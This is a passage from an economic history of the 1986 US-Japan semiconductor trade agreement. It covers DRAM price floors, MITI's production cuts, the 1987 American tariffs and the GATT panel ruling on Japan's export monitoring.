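where a measures the size of the market and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly buyers react to price. Flamm estimates e at about 1.5 for the 1M DRAM. Say that in the second quarter the price would otherwise have been $2.20, the full cost of the chip, and that buyers would have taken 10 million chips. At the floor of $2.97 they take 10 × 1.35^(−1.5), or about 6.4 million. The floor has cut sales by 36 percent.

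An output cap of 6.4 million chips would have produced the same price of $2.97. If the demand curve is fixed and known, a government can reach the same price and quantity with either a price floor or an output cap.

But nobody knows the demand curve that well. Flamm cites other estimates of the elasticity of demand, e, as high as 2.3, at which the same floor would cut sales by half. Officials therefore have to guess how much a price floor will reduce sales or how much an output cap will raise prices.

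If demand doubles, buyers want 12.8 million chips at the $2.97 floor, and firms with the capacity may sell them all. Under the cap, buyers still get 6.4 million, and the price rises to about $4.71. A floor has no effect when the market price is above it. A government that wants fewer chips in the world would therefore find it useless in a boom, which is probably when it would most want a limit. During a later DRAM shortage, a defender of the agreement argued in Tech Monitor that the agreement had no effect on prices as long as imports sold for more than they cost. That is true of the floor alone, but not of the production cuts MITI made to support it.

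Supporting a price floor by restricting output would require large cuts. With a price elasticity of demand (e) of 1.5, if every producer worldwide cut output by 10 percent, the price would rise by only about 7 percent. To close a price gap of 35 percent, they would have to cut output by more than a third.

### The first floors, August 1986

Commerce issued the first FMVs in August 1986, before the two governments formally signed the main agreement. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled.

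Irwin blames the high floors on old production data, which is the problem in the worked example. The GAO adds that Japanese manufacturers had at first refused to hand over their cost data. Without current figures from the firms, Commerce had to use older ones. The refusal hurt any firm that wanted to keep selling in the United States, because its floor was then higher than its real costs justified.

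Computer makers were shocked. They had seen the huge dumping margins during the talks but had taken them for a bargaining tool and never expected to pay prices based on them. The American Electronics Association warned that its members might have to move production abroad. The Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association asked the commerce secretary to change the method. The SIA brought Commerce better data, and prices came down with the next quarter's FMVs.

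With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers would have bought about 65 percent fewer chips if the doubled price had lasted and they had had no other source. But they could buy chips abroad. A spokesman for one electronics firm told the GAO he believed no American sales ever took place at those prices, because companies that needed chips to stay in business found them overseas. So the first floors moved purchases out of the United States, and there is no sign that they reduced anyone's chip production. An output cap would have avoided this problem, but only if it covered every country that made the chips.

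### Pricing ahead of falling costs

Many economists thought the cost test behind the floors was wrong in principle, because a firm can have legitimate reasons to sell below its current full cost, either during a slump or when it expects its costs to fall as it gains production experience. Setting prices with those lower future costs in mind is called forward pricing.

The economist Michael Spence worked out the extreme case in 1981. In his model, a firm ignores its current marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip) and behaves from the start as if that cost had already fallen to its level at the end of the product's life. In the worked example, the firm would plan its first-quarter output around roughly the fourth quarter's cost. Spence's model predicts a flat price over a chip's whole life, but real DRAM prices fall steeply. Flamm attributes the difference to factory capacity, which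 firms in Spence's model can expand at will. Real firms have to choose their capacity in advance and cannot flood the market in the first months, when yields are low.

Flamm uses his own model, which adds the capacity constraint, to work out when firms with no plan to hurt anyone would sell below cost. One of his results assumes that new firms keep entering until nobody earns more than a normal profit over the life of a chip. Total revenue then equals total cost, so if the price is above average cost in some months, it has to be below it in others. In theory an accountant could spread the research and factory costs so that price and cost matched at every moment, but no ordinary accounting rule does this. A rule that the price may never fall below average cost therefore in effect requires chipmakers to earn more than a normal profit.

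Flamm then simulates the 1M DRAM over a five-year life. Costs fall by about 29 percent with each doubling of experience, e is 1.5, and a firm must spend $250 million to $500 million on research before starting. (Baldwin and Krugman meant to use a similar learning rate in their study of the 16K chip, but Flamm notes that they misread the figure and used one that implies only about 18 percent.) Between nine and fourteen firms enter. Their price is below marginal cost for about the first two months and below average cost for the first 19 to 21 months. Under a test like Commerce's, all of them would be dumping for a third of the product's life.

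The simulation assumes that experience builds up separately in each factory. When Flamm lets it build up across a whole company instead, only three or four firms survive, which does not match the real industry. The model also assumes that demand never slumps, and Yun-Wing Sung, who commented on the paper, objected that it leaves out firms that enter later and push prices down. Because of these limits, the exact dates are not very reliable. The argument about average cost is more reliable because it depends on entry and not on the particular numbers.

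Andrew Dick, another economist who studied chip dumping, expected below-cost sales to come at the start of a chip's life. Flamm shows that they can also come in the middle or at the end, depending on the assumptions. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, applies the objection to the agreement itself, arguing that the floor ignored the learning curve and guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, most of them Japanese.

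Forward pricing can justify a low price on a new chip, such as the 256K in its first years or the 1M, but not on the 64K DRAM, which by 1985 was near the end of its life and had few cost savings left. In Flamm's model, a firm with no strategic aim never sells below marginal cost at that stage.

When the Japanese firm Oki challenged the 64K ruling in court, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, offered other explanations for the chip's low price. According to the *Brief by the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (1987), buyers were switching to the 256K, and demand for all DRAMs had grown far less than producers had planned for. Either could push a competitive price below average cost. When Congress wrote the rules in 1974, it said that selling off an outgoing model below cost could be normal business. Commerce had not examined whether this applied to the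 64K. It disregarded a firm's below-cost sales in Japan whenever they made up more than 10 percent of its sales there over six months. The FTC asked the court to send the case back, arguing that the law required Commerce to examine the reasons for those sales.

### Predation and overcapacity

The defenders of the floors had two replies. One was that the low prices were predatory, meaning that Japanese firms were selling at a loss to drive American firms out and would raise prices once they had gone. American antitrust law could address this at home but had little power over a company in Tokyo, so testing whether imports were priced below cost could serve as a rough substitute. Flamm grants that such a test can make sense, though he would base it on marginal cost and apply it less strictly to new products. He does not try to settle whether there was predation in DRAMs, but he cites the economist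 Paul Milgrom's view that predation is most tempting in growing, high-technology industries.

The evidence of predation was thin. The FTC's *Posthearing Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (1986) points out that American shipments of Japanese 64K DRAMs fell by 29 percent between 1984 and 1985, while those of American-made chips fell by 21 percent, although a predator should be gaining sales. This is not conclusive, because Japanese firms were also moving on to the 256K. A bigger problem with the predation claim is that six rival companies would have had to share years of losses and then keep newcomers out long enough to recover them, and Korean firms were already entering the market.

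The overcapacity argument was the better reply because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If large, diversified companies keep unneeded factories running at a loss, prices can stay below full cost for years, and the firms with the least money, not necessarily the least efficient ones, will give up first. The GAO considered excess capacity more important than dumping to the American industry's long-run health. Chipmakers also argued that high-volume memory chips were "technology drivers." Firms learned the manufacturing skills they needed for everything else by making these chips, they said, so a company forced out of DRAMs would fall behind in other chips too.

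A price floor closes factories indirectly, and only if high-cost firms lose sales and leave the market. The agreement did not specify how the two countries' industries should shrink or how fast, and negotiators on both sides had expected demand to recover sooner than it did. In April 1987, while the glut continued, the GAO reported that MITI was ordering the same production cuts for high-cost and low-cost firms, and that some American officials doubted whether the ministry wanted Japan's capacity to shrink.

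## How MITI and Japanese firms carried out the restraint

MITI had no legal power to order chipmakers to make fewer chips, so it asked them to, a practice known in Japan as administrative guidance. Firms may lawfully ignore such requests but usually have a reason to comply, often because the ministry controls something else they need. By 1986 chipmakers depended on MITI much less than they had in the 1950s, but they still needed its license to export chips.

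Much of the detail comes from GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of the panel that heard the European Community's complaint. Japan wanted to convince the panel that its measures were mild and voluntary. The Europeans responded by citing a position paper that Japan had given the United States in April 1987, shortly before the American tariffs took effect, to show how much it had done. Japan had reason to understate its measures to the panel and overstate them to the United States, so the points on which the two accounts agree are fairly reliable.

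### From a price promise to a production cut

Japan told the panel that MITI had gone beyond the price floors because the floors had side effects. As sales in the United States fell, firms offered more chips in Japan, and prices there dropped rapidly. Brokers bought chips in Japan and resold them in third countries, where American buyers were already shopping to avoid the floors.

As long as firms kept making as many chips as before, they had to sell the surplus somewhere, so MITI turned to limiting output. Irwin describes MITI's solution as an "antidumping VER," a voluntary export restraint that aims at a price instead of a quantity. He considers this harder to administer than an ordinary VER because the ministry has to revise its target quantity whenever demand changes.

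### Requests and price reports

MITI began by meeting with producers and exporters. In September 1986, and again in March and May 1987, the minister and the head of the ministry's machinery and information bureau asked them to avoid dumping. The officials pointed out the likely consequences of refusing, and MITI repeated the request to any firm that did not comply. One of the March meetings was an emergency session with the chairman or president of each of the ten major chip companies. A ministry can only work this way in an industry with few firms.

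MITI also required manufacturers and exporters by law to report their export prices and, periodically, their costs. Anyone who failed to report, or reported falsely, faced up to six months' imprisonment or a fine of up to ¥200,000, about $1,200 at the average exchange rate for 1986. A company that truthfully reported a very low price broke no law. If MITI found a price "extremely below" cost, it told the company that it was concerned.

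### Export licenses

Japan already required export licenses for chips because of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In November 1986 MITI began using the license applications to check prices as well. Contracts worth less than ¥1 million needed no license, so some exporters avoided the check by splitting large orders. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to ¥50,000. At $2 for a 256K DRAM, an exporter could ship about 3,000 chips at a time without a license under the old threshold and about 150 under the new one.

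The number of applications almost doubled, and processing took from a couple of weeks to several months. In February MITI started asking for extra documents when an application looked suspicious, because some traders were cheating through package deals (presumably by hiding a low chip price inside a larger sale).

Japan told GATT that MITI had never refused a license because of a price and that exporters who blamed delays on their pricing had misunderstood. Irwin describes the delays as a form of pressure, writing that they "could unexpectedly arise for recalcitrant firms." Dataquest's *Semiconductor User Information Service Newsletters 1986-1987* (1987), written for companies that bought chips, describes MITI's control of licenses as an effective way to persuade manufacturers.

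The procedure supports the critics. Until November 1987, MITI issued a license only after finishing both the COCOM check and the price check. A suspicious price could therefore delay an application even if no official meant to punish the exporter. Chip prices could halve in three months, so a long delay could cost a firm much of the value of a sale. MITI separated the two checks that November, after the European complaint had reached the panel.

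### The quarterly forecasts

Four times a year, MITI sent questionnaires about production and demand to all chip manufacturers and the major users. It drafted a forecast from the answers, put it before a committee of manufacturers, users, academics and other experts, and then published it. Although this was formally a statistical service, MITI also told manufacturers that their production should reflect "real demand" and expected each to bring its output almost into line with the forecast. Tech Monitor described the forecasts as closer to mandates.

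MITI used this roundabout method because Japan's antimonopoly law prohibited firms from conspiring to limit output. Japan told the panel that the government did not allocate production to individual companies. But when a ministry asks every firm for the same percentage cut, each can work out its own quota from its output in an earlier quarter, without talking to the others. Equal percentage cuts also preserve each firm's market share, which makes them easier to accept.

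### Evasion, September 1986 to January 1987

The restraint worked badly for the first few months. In late October the SIA complained that Japanese firms were still dumping chips in third countries. After talks with USTR, MITI issued a directive telling firms to stop, but prices outside the United States stayed low.

The firms had an incentive to cheat. If a company that makes 15 percent of the world's DRAMs cuts its output by a tenth, world supply falls by 1.5 percent and, with Flamm's elasticity of 1.5, the price rises by about 1 percent. The company then sells a tenth fewer chips for a price only about 1 percent higher, while its rivals get the higher price on everything they sell. Each firm would rather leave the cutting to the others, unless it believes they will cut only if it does.

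In the autumn of 1986 the firms had little reason to believe this. MITI had made requests but had not yet tightened the licensing rules, and the Japanese electronics association already felt that the ministry had abandoned it in the negotiations. A manufacturer could also sell cheap chips in Japan and let a broker export them.

According to Irwin, one of the least cooperative firms was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments. It resisted both cutting output and observing its price floor on sales to the United States. Its American parent had supported Micron's dumping petition, but the subsidiary made its chips in Japan, faced the same restrictions as its Japanese competitors, and had as much to gain as they did from leaving the output cuts to other firms.

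### The cuts of 1987

Irwin writes that MITI recommended a 10 percent production cut in February 1987, but the Japanese position paper gives much larger figures. It reports that MITI told companies in February to cut first-quarter production to 23 percent below the level of the last quarter of 1986, and in March to cut second-quarter production to 32 percent below that same level. The second request amounted to a cut of about 12 percent from the first-quarter target, so Irwin's 10 percent may be a rounded version of the March request.

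Dataquest reported almost the same cuts for the 256K DRAM and put the second-quarter target at 118 million chips. The other quantities here follow from that number:

| Quarter | Cut from the last quarter of 1986 | Implied Japanese output of 256K DRAMs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1986 | – | about 174 million |
| First quarter of 1987 | 23 percent | about 134 million |
| Second quarter of 1987 | 32 percent | 118 million |

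Japanese firms shipped 62 percent of the world's 256K DRAMs in 1986. If they cut their output by 32 percent and nobody else produced more, world supply would fall by about a fifth. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, this would raise the price by about 16 percent.

Japan told the panel that no production controls existed. That is hard to accept, because the Japanese government had given Washington the percentages. Whether firms cut output by the full amounts is less certain. Dataquest's first-quarter figure was an estimate, and in April the firm still doubted that companies would follow MITI's instructions for the second quarter.

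Output figures for individual firms are scarce. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba had confirmed that MITI quotas governed its production of 1M DRAMs and that it was making only half as many as it had planned for 1987. Hitachi also said that it followed the ministry's guidelines. MITI flatly denied setting limits on the 1M chip. Toshiba's admission is the best evidence that the guidance worked as a quota, but Japan told the panel that some manufacturers found it convenient to blame MITI when they had their own commercial reasons for not delivering chips to foreign customers.

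There are better figures for the firms' chip businesses as a whole. The table takes production values from *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons 1999) and investment estimates from *Japanese Industry Trends* (Ohtake 1988), which Ohtake, a Dataquest analyst, presented to clients. All amounts are in billions of yen and cover every kind of chip.

| Firm | Output, 1986 | Output, 1987 | Investment, 1984 | Investment, 1986 | Investment, 1987 | Investment, 1988 |
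|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 460 | 510 | 140 | 102 | 40 | 50 |
| Hitachi | 385 | 410 | 130 | 65 | 40 | 58 |
| Toshiba | 410 | 470 | 148 | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| Fujitsu | 201 | 247 | 125 | 58 | 39.7 | 47 |

All four firms produced more chips by value in 1987 than in 1986, despite cutting memory chip output. Higher memory prices and production of other kinds of chip more than made up for the lost volume.

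Investment fell much further than output. Ohtake estimates that combined investment by nine Japanese chipmakers dropped from ¥799 billion in 1984 to ¥293 billion in 1987. Flamm argued in a 1996 book, *Mismanaged Trade*, that MITI pressed firms to hold back investment even after demand had recovered. But spending had been falling since 1985, before the agreement, and the firms had just lost a great deal of money on surplus factories. A Hitachi spokesman told Reuters in December 1987, "We invested too much and when the recession came, we suffered" (Sieg, in *Japanese rein in chip output*).

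Parsons tested Flamm's claim against firm-level data and got mixed results. Toshiba, which led the DRAM market, kept its investment low relative to its production through the late 1980s, as Flamm's account would predict. NEC also made many memory chips, but its ratio of investment to production rose strongly after 1987. These totals do not show that MITI held down investment across the industry, though they could hide restraint in DRAMs because memory was only about 30 percent of Japanese chip production.

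Some firms were also expanding abroad. In September 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *MITI Plans to Drive Up Chip Prices* reported that NEC planned to double its monthly production of 256K DRAMs in Singapore to 1 million, and that Hitachi planned to double its production in Malaysia to 800,000. This expansion gave the firms little way around MITI's restraint. The two plants together would have made about 5 million chips a quarter, and a ministry official said that firms were moving only assembly, so the silicon presumably still came from Japan.

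### Why firms complied

Japan told the panel that the manufacturers had learned from their disputes with the United States and now saw below-cost pricing as harmful to themselves. It also said that MITI could see every company's costs and prices, so its monitoring helped "to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating." If so, MITI was solving the problem that had undermined the restraint in 1986, because a firm that trusted the ministry to notice cheating had less reason to cheat first.

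The Europeans thought fear was a stronger reason for the firms to comply. Japan had made a commitment to the United States, so its firms could expect binding controls if the requests failed. The American tariffs of April 1987 made that threat more believable. They applied to televisions, computers and power tools, many of them made by the chipmakers. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased with the tariffs because they gave the firms a reason to listen to the ministry.

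The firms' behavior in different markets suggests that binding rules mattered. GAO reported in April 1987 that, according to American government data, Japanese firms had satisfactorily stopped dumping in the United States but were still dumping in third countries. The same companies were selling the same chips in both places, and officials had their cost data. But for American sales the firms had signed agreements that the Commerce Department could enforce with duties, while elsewhere they faced only MITI's requests. Some of the difference is probably due to the American price floors, which had pushed surplus chips into other markets.

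Demand recovered during 1987, which made it easy for firms to avoid selling below cost but also tempted them to produce more. They may have resisted because they were already moving to the 1M DRAM and did not mind if a shortage of 256K DRAMs pushed customers toward it. By September, according to Dataquest, most makers of 256K DRAMs were running at full capacity and were reluctant to add more. By then, capacity as well as MITI was limiting supply.

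### When demand recovered

MITI could use its cost data to check whether a firm was selling too cheaply, but not to forecast world demand for chips. In April 1987 Dataquest expected demand for 256K DRAMs to reach 850 million that year. If Japanese firms kept their output at 118 million a quarter, producers elsewhere would have to more than triple theirs to meet that demand. Dataquest thought this unlikely and warned of a possible shortage of more than 200 million chips.

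Chipmakers and analysts told Reuters at the end of the year that the cuts had coincided with the recovery and caused a shortage. Dataquest believed that MITI had few people working on matching production to demand and tended to set output too low. The ministry had good reason to be cautious, because American tariffs were already in force and overproduction would have brought new accusations of dumping.

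MITI eventually asked manufacturers to produce more, and by December Dataquest was describing a "relaxation" of the controls, though it did not expect buyers to feel the full effect until mid-1988. MITI still published figures for the industry to follow after the policy changed. One later forecast, apparently for the second quarter of 1988, called for 159.9 million 256K DRAMs, 36 percent more than the target a year earlier, and 43.5 million 1M chips.

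### American objections to the production cuts

Micron complained that a 10 percent cut was too small, while the SIA objected to any production cuts. The SIA's president, Andrew Procassini, said that MITI was supposed to make firms price their chips at or above cost but was creating shortages to drive up prices. The association had spent two years demanding an end to low Japanese prices, but in a September 1987 report to President Reagan it blamed Japan's production controls and floor prices for high prices and short supplies in the United States.

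Irwin finds this criticism baffling, since the SIA apparently wanted Japanese firms to charge more without selling less. Prestowitz, who had helped to start the 256K case on the American side, wrote that the United States had asked Japan to force its companies to make a profit, which amounted to a "government-led cartel." He thought it ironic that American free traders had demanded this, but he considered the production cuts a logical response. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War*, which opposed the agreement, had already called it a cartel in 1987 and the American tariffs a sanction to enforce it. *Flawed Policy*, Hart's 1997 review of Flamm's book in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes the book's main argument as being that the agreement unintentionally encouraged a cartel, which MITI guided at first and the firms later ran themselves.

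Irwin and Prestowitz are right that during the glut of winter 1986–87, insisting on higher prices also meant asking for fewer sales. But Irwin presents the SIA's complaint as a response to the February cut, although the statement he cites dates from September, when chips were scarce. By then a price floor alone would no longer have limited output, but MITI's guidance was still holding production down. The complaint was therefore more reasonable in September than it would have been in February, although the SIA had not explained how Japan was supposed to raise prices during the glut without cutting output.

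The association also had a political reason to distance itself from the cuts, because its members included IBM and other large chip buyers. Before the GATT panel, the US government attributed chip price movements to exchange rates, contract timing, product cycles, dumping investigations and rising demand for products that used chips, and left out MITI's production cuts.

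## Sales to third countries, American sanctions and the GATT ruling

MITI cut production largely to raise chip prices outside the United States, where Japanese firms were still selling cheaply in early 1987. Washington treated these cheap sales as a breach of the agreement and punished Japan with tariffs. The European Community complained to GATT that MITI was trying to raise prices, because European computer makers wanted cheap chips.

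### Why a price floor in one country leaks

American chipmakers had insisted on higher Japanese prices worldwide because a price floor in the United States alone would drive buyers abroad and leave the chipmakers competing with cheap Japanese chips in other markets. Some buyers did go abroad, and some of the cheap chips sold there ended up in the United States.

Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car trunk holds about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price gap saved the buyer about $50,000 a load. The gap was probably that wide only briefly. In late September 1986, when the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled, the European contract price was $1.88, according to Dataquest figures that the United States gave the GATT panel. By the end of December the European price was $2.30 and the American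 price about $2.20. Asian prices may have been lower. The GAO found no reliable figures on how many chips the brokers were moving.

American officials told the Europeans that Japan had to monitor its chip prices in every market because chips could otherwise reach the United States through third countries. The European Community replied that the same reasoning would let any country control its exports of any product to the whole world if a single importing country agreed. It also suspected that Washington wanted foreign chip users to pay more because the agreement had raised costs for their American competitors.

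### Japan's two promises

In the text that GATT circulated to its members, Japan accepts a much firmer duty for the American market than for the rest of the world:

| | Chips sold to the United States | Chips sold to third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's duty | Monitor costs and prices, and "take appropriate actions" to prevent exports below fair value | "Monitor, as appropriate," costs and export prices |
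| Price standard | Each company's own fair value | None stated |
| If Washington suspects dumping | Special consultations, normally over within 14 days | Only the general consultations that cover the whole agreement |
| Remedy in American dumping law | Duties | None |

The stated purpose of both clauses is to prevent dumping. Irwin thinks this made Japan responsible to some degree for the result, though MITI later denied it. The president went further in his tariff proclamation of 17 April 1987, accusing Japan of breaking a commitment to prevent dumping by monitoring costs and prices (Reagan Library, 1987).

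On the wording alone, Japan had the better case, because the negotiators wrote "appropriate actions" into one clause and left it out of the other. But Japan knew what the American chipmakers expected. In April 1987 it assured Washington that it had acted to ensure its firms were not selling below cost in third countries, so by then it was behaving as if it had made the stronger promise.

No authority had ruled that Japanese firms were dumping in third-country markets. Under GATT rules, the importing country decides whether cheap goods are injuring its industry and whether to tax them. GATT's Anti-Dumping Code let one country ask another to act on its behalf, but the Europeans said the United States had never asked them to.

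### How Washington detected the cheap sales

The Commerce Department compared Japanese prices in third countries with its own estimates of fair value. It found that on 28 February 1987, the deadline for ending the dumping, Japanese DRAMs were selling for an average of 59.4 percent of fair value and EPROMs for 63.6 percent. (Canada later quoted these figures to the GATT panel from a White House fact sheet.) At that average, the price of a DRAM would have had to rise by 68 percent to comply.

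Some of this gap may have come from out-of-date cost data. If costs were falling by 20 percent a quarter, such data could put fair value 35 percent above a firm's current full cost. Old data alone cannot explain the finding, however, because even then a firm selling at 59.4 percent of fair value would have recovered only about 80 percent of its current full cost.

Japanese officials denied that their firms were dumping and offered to exchange price data with the Americans to prove it. According to Irwin, in March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese chipmaker Oki in Hong Kong into selling DRAMs below the American price floor, and US trade officials then presented the invoices to the Japanese negotiators.

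The invoices were embarrassing, but they proved little about how common such sales were. The Commerce Department's price comparison was better evidence of a general problem. Oki's price floor legally covered only its sales to the United States, so selling cheaply in Hong Kong did not break its agreement with the department.

### The tariffs of April 1987

At the end of January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution calling on the administration to force compliance. Irwin reports that even agencies that had opposed the agreement now wanted strong measures, because they feared how Congress would react to another failed deal with Japan. Chip buyers, many of whom had disliked the agreement, also supported enforcement, telling the GAO that "a deal's a deal." The industry generally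 accepted sanctions as long as they did not hurt American chip users.

President Reagan announced the tariffs on 27 March. In his *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, he complained that dumping had continued despite monthly consultations and repeated Japanese assurances. He added that Japan's latest measures had encouraged him enough not to end the agreement.

The 100 percent tariffs took effect on 17 April and covered $300 million worth of laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools. The Commerce Department had earlier suggested $1 billion. Officials chose goods that were made by the main Japanese chip companies, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, but that Americans could also buy from other producers. In his statement that day, also in the Reagan Library, Reagan claimed that this was true of all the goods, though Irwin makes an exception for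 laptops.

The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign sales in Japan. It lifted the tariffs in three steps:

| Date | Amount lifted | Complaint | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | $51 million | Third-country dumping | Dumping of one of the two products was declining |
| November 1987 | $84 million | Third-country dumping | Dumping of both DRAMs and EPROMs had stopped |
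| June 1991 | $165 million | Market access | Japan signed a new agreement |

The June 1987 step came just before a summit of the seven leading industrial countries, and Irwin thinks diplomacy played a part in it. When Reagan announced the second step on 4 November, he said Japan had assured him that it placed no restrictions on the production, supply or shipment of chips (Reagan Library). Yet seven months earlier Japan had told Washington exactly how far it was asking its firms to cut production.

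Reagan presented the case as proof that Section 301 worked and used it to argue against a law that would force presidents to retaliate. The threat of tariffs seems to have worked, since MITI asked for production cuts in February and March, before any tariff took effect. The effect of the tariffs themselves is harder to isolate. The European contract price of a 256K DRAM rose from $1.90 in early April to $2.50 in mid-June and $2.75 in early October, but the production cuts and the recovery in demand were pushing it up over the same months.

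### Why the tariffs strengthened MITI

Before the tariffs, a Japanese firm that sold chips cheaply in Singapore risked little more than another request from MITI. Afterward, those sales could prolong a tariff on the firm's own televisions or computers, so the head of a large electronics company had a reason to restrain the chip division to protect the others. Each firm also had a reason to want its rivals to stop selling cheaply, because one company's cheap exports could keep the tariffs in place for all of them.

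MITI's requests therefore carried more weight, which its officials may have welcomed, but Japan still formally objected to the tariffs. In August 1987 it condemned them as a clear violation of GATT rules, and in November it said it intended to ask for a panel to rule on them.

The tariffs put little pressure on independent brokers, which exported no televisions, and presumably little on Texas Instruments' uncooperative Japanese subsidiary. MITI relied on its tighter export licensing to control the brokers. The *International Economic Review*, a newsletter written by economists at the U.S. International Trade Commission, reported in June 1988 that the grey market had quickly dried up once MITI restricted production and checked smaller shipments.

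### The countries that had not signed

The European Community held two rounds of talks with Japan and asked for a GATT panel in February 1987. It brought the case against Japan alone, although the United States had demanded the export controls and defended them at the hearings. The Europeans described the agreement as a pact between two governments to raise the price of important components for buyers everywhere except in Japan. Chips were still cheaper inside Japan, which gave Japanese electronics makers an advantage over their foreign competitors.

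Several other governments sent the panel their own complaints:

| Government | Price increase claimed | Problems with supply |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | DRAMs from $1.80 to $2.70 | Waits of up to three months, compared with four to six weeks before |
| Hong Kong | 64K DRAMs up 30 to 40 percent and 256K DRAMs up 20 to 50 percent, July 1986 to July 1987 | Late or missing export licenses |
| Australia | Memory chips from A$4.16 to A$6.20 within a few months in 1987 | Waits of six to eight weeks for 256K DRAMs and up to six months for some other chips |
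| Brazil | 256K memory chips up 10 to 25 percent | Trouble finding suppliers outside Japan and the United States |

Singapore said that small local assembly companies had suffered most because they had no long-term contracts and could not afford to hold large stocks. Canada gave no figures, but both Canada and Australia feared that other countries would copy the agreement. Australia called it a government-sanctioned cartel.

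These governments had reason to make the losses look large, and the price evidence depends heavily on which dates are compared. The European contract price of a 256K DRAM was $2.50 at the end of August 1986, fell well below $2, and was back at $2.50 a year later. According to Japan's figures, the price of a representative 256K DRAM exported to Europe was about ¥286 in September 1986, ¥245 in July 1987 and ¥297 the next month. The panel found only "some evidence" that export prices had risen. The complaints about delays are more convincing, since Japan admitted that some licenses had taken months.

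The Europeans were complaining about high prices while investigating Japanese firms for selling DRAMs and EPROMs in Europe at up to 30 percent below cost. Both complaints could be true, although the United States argued that they contradicted each other. If MITI pushed the price of a chip from $1.80 to $2.20, for example, buyers would pay more, but the chip might still sell for less than a constructed cost of $3.

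### Japan's defense

Article XI of GATT bans restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges. Japan argued that it had imposed no restriction, because it had only watched prices and made requests that firms were free to ignore. It said the firms had decided to stop selling below cost for their own commercial reasons, and that GATT does not govern private decisions. Japan told the panel that its society was "not so feudalistic" that companies did whatever officials asked. It also argued that GATT condemned dumping, so preventing it was in the spirit of the treaty.

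The Europeans argued that the firms feared binding controls. They also warned that exempting informal measures would favor countries that preferred to govern through requests, since a government could limit exports through meetings with executives when a law with the same effect would break the rules. This second argument was the strongest in the case because it did not depend on how obedient Japanese firms really were.

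Japan had also weakened its own position in an earlier dispute. In 1987, to defend its import quotas on farm products, it had to show that government measures were limiting domestic supply. It argued that a measure's legal status was irrelevant as long as the measure worked, and the panel accepted that administrative guidance could count as a government measure in Japan.

### The panel's test

The chip panel noted that Article XI refers to "measures" and not only to laws or regulations. But it did not want to treat every conversation between officials and companies as a trade restriction, so it set two conditions for a nonbinding request to count:

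1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that firms had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply.
2. The restriction depends essentially on government action or intervention.

The panel reasoned that Japanese firms had an incentive to comply because they knew, by April 1987 at the latest, that their government had promised the United States to stop certain sales. In its view, they also knew that breaking the promise would hurt Japan and that MITI had the cost and price data to identify anyone responsible.

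For the second condition, the panel cited the firms' evasion between September 1986 and January 1987, before MITI tightened its controls. If the firms had been acting purely in their own interest, they should have cut back without MITI's pressure. The comparison is imperfect, because American pressure was also growing in early 1987, but it fits Japan's own statement to the panel that the whole system would collapse if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI.

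The GATT panel concluded that the requests, compulsory price reports, monitoring and production forecasts together worked like a formal system of export control, differing from binding rules in "form rather than substance." It also ruled that the licensing delays of up to three months broke Article XI on their own.

The panel relied on a 1978 ruling to show that a minimum price is a restriction even when it sets no limit on quantity. In *Japan—Trade in Semi-Conductors*, a case note she wrote while working at USTR, Porges (1989) identifies that case as one about the European Community's minimum import price for tomato concentrate. The earlier panel had applied the rule against the Community, and the same rule helped the Community win the chip case.

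The panel rejected Japan's appeal to the spirit of the dumping rules because those rules allow importing countries to impose duties but do not address what exporting countries may do. It also rejected the Europeans' argument that only an importing country may act against dumping, and it found no evidence for their claim that Japan was favoring American chips over European ones in its home market.

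### After the ruling

GATT's members adopted the report on 4 May 1988. The panel had ruled on how Japan carried out the agreement but not on the agreement itself, which left room for three interpretations. According to the International Trade Commission's economists, the Europeans thought Japan had to drop the third-country part. The Americans thought the panel objected mainly to limits on supply, so Japan could go on checking each company's prices. Japan seemed to think it had to end formal monitoring but could still publish forecasts and offer guidance.

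Japan also described the ruling differently to each side to suit its own interests. A MITI official told Reuters in April 1988 that Tokyo was telling Washington it could no longer use any of its measures, while telling the Europeans that the panel had banned only the combination of them (the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). Japan could not satisfy both sides because it had promised the United States what GATT did not allow, and the official said it needed room to maneuver, "otherwise we will be squeezed."

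Japan announced its solution at a GATT meeting in March 1989. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that the government would collect export prices only after the chips had left the country and would not use price to control exports. It would abolish the committee responsible for the quarterly production forecasts. It would still ask firms, but only in general terms, not to sell below cost. The Europeans welcomed the changes and reserved their rights. Other members said they would wait to see how the system worked in practice, since Japanese companies were known to treat official advice as an instruction.

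The concession did Japan little harm at the time. Chips were scarce in 1988, and industry analysts had told Reuters that dumping was unlikely to return soon even if the monitoring stopped.

In 1989, Irwin reports, the European Community made its own agreement with Japan, setting minimum prices for chips sold in Europe. It had opened dumping investigations into Japanese EPROMs and DRAMs in April and July 1987, at the request of European chipmakers. The Community wanted to protect its chipmakers as well as keep its computer makers supplied, and it had objected mainly to the United States and Japan setting prices without it.

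The ruling also created a problem for exporters that agreed to limit their exports. Porges cites guidelines from November 1988 in which the US Justice Department said it would probably not bring an antitrust case over a voluntary export restraint that clearly resulted from a foreign government's official action. Exporters therefore had reason to want their government to order the restraint openly, to protect them from American antitrust law. But an open order also made it easier for another country to challenge the restraint under GATT.

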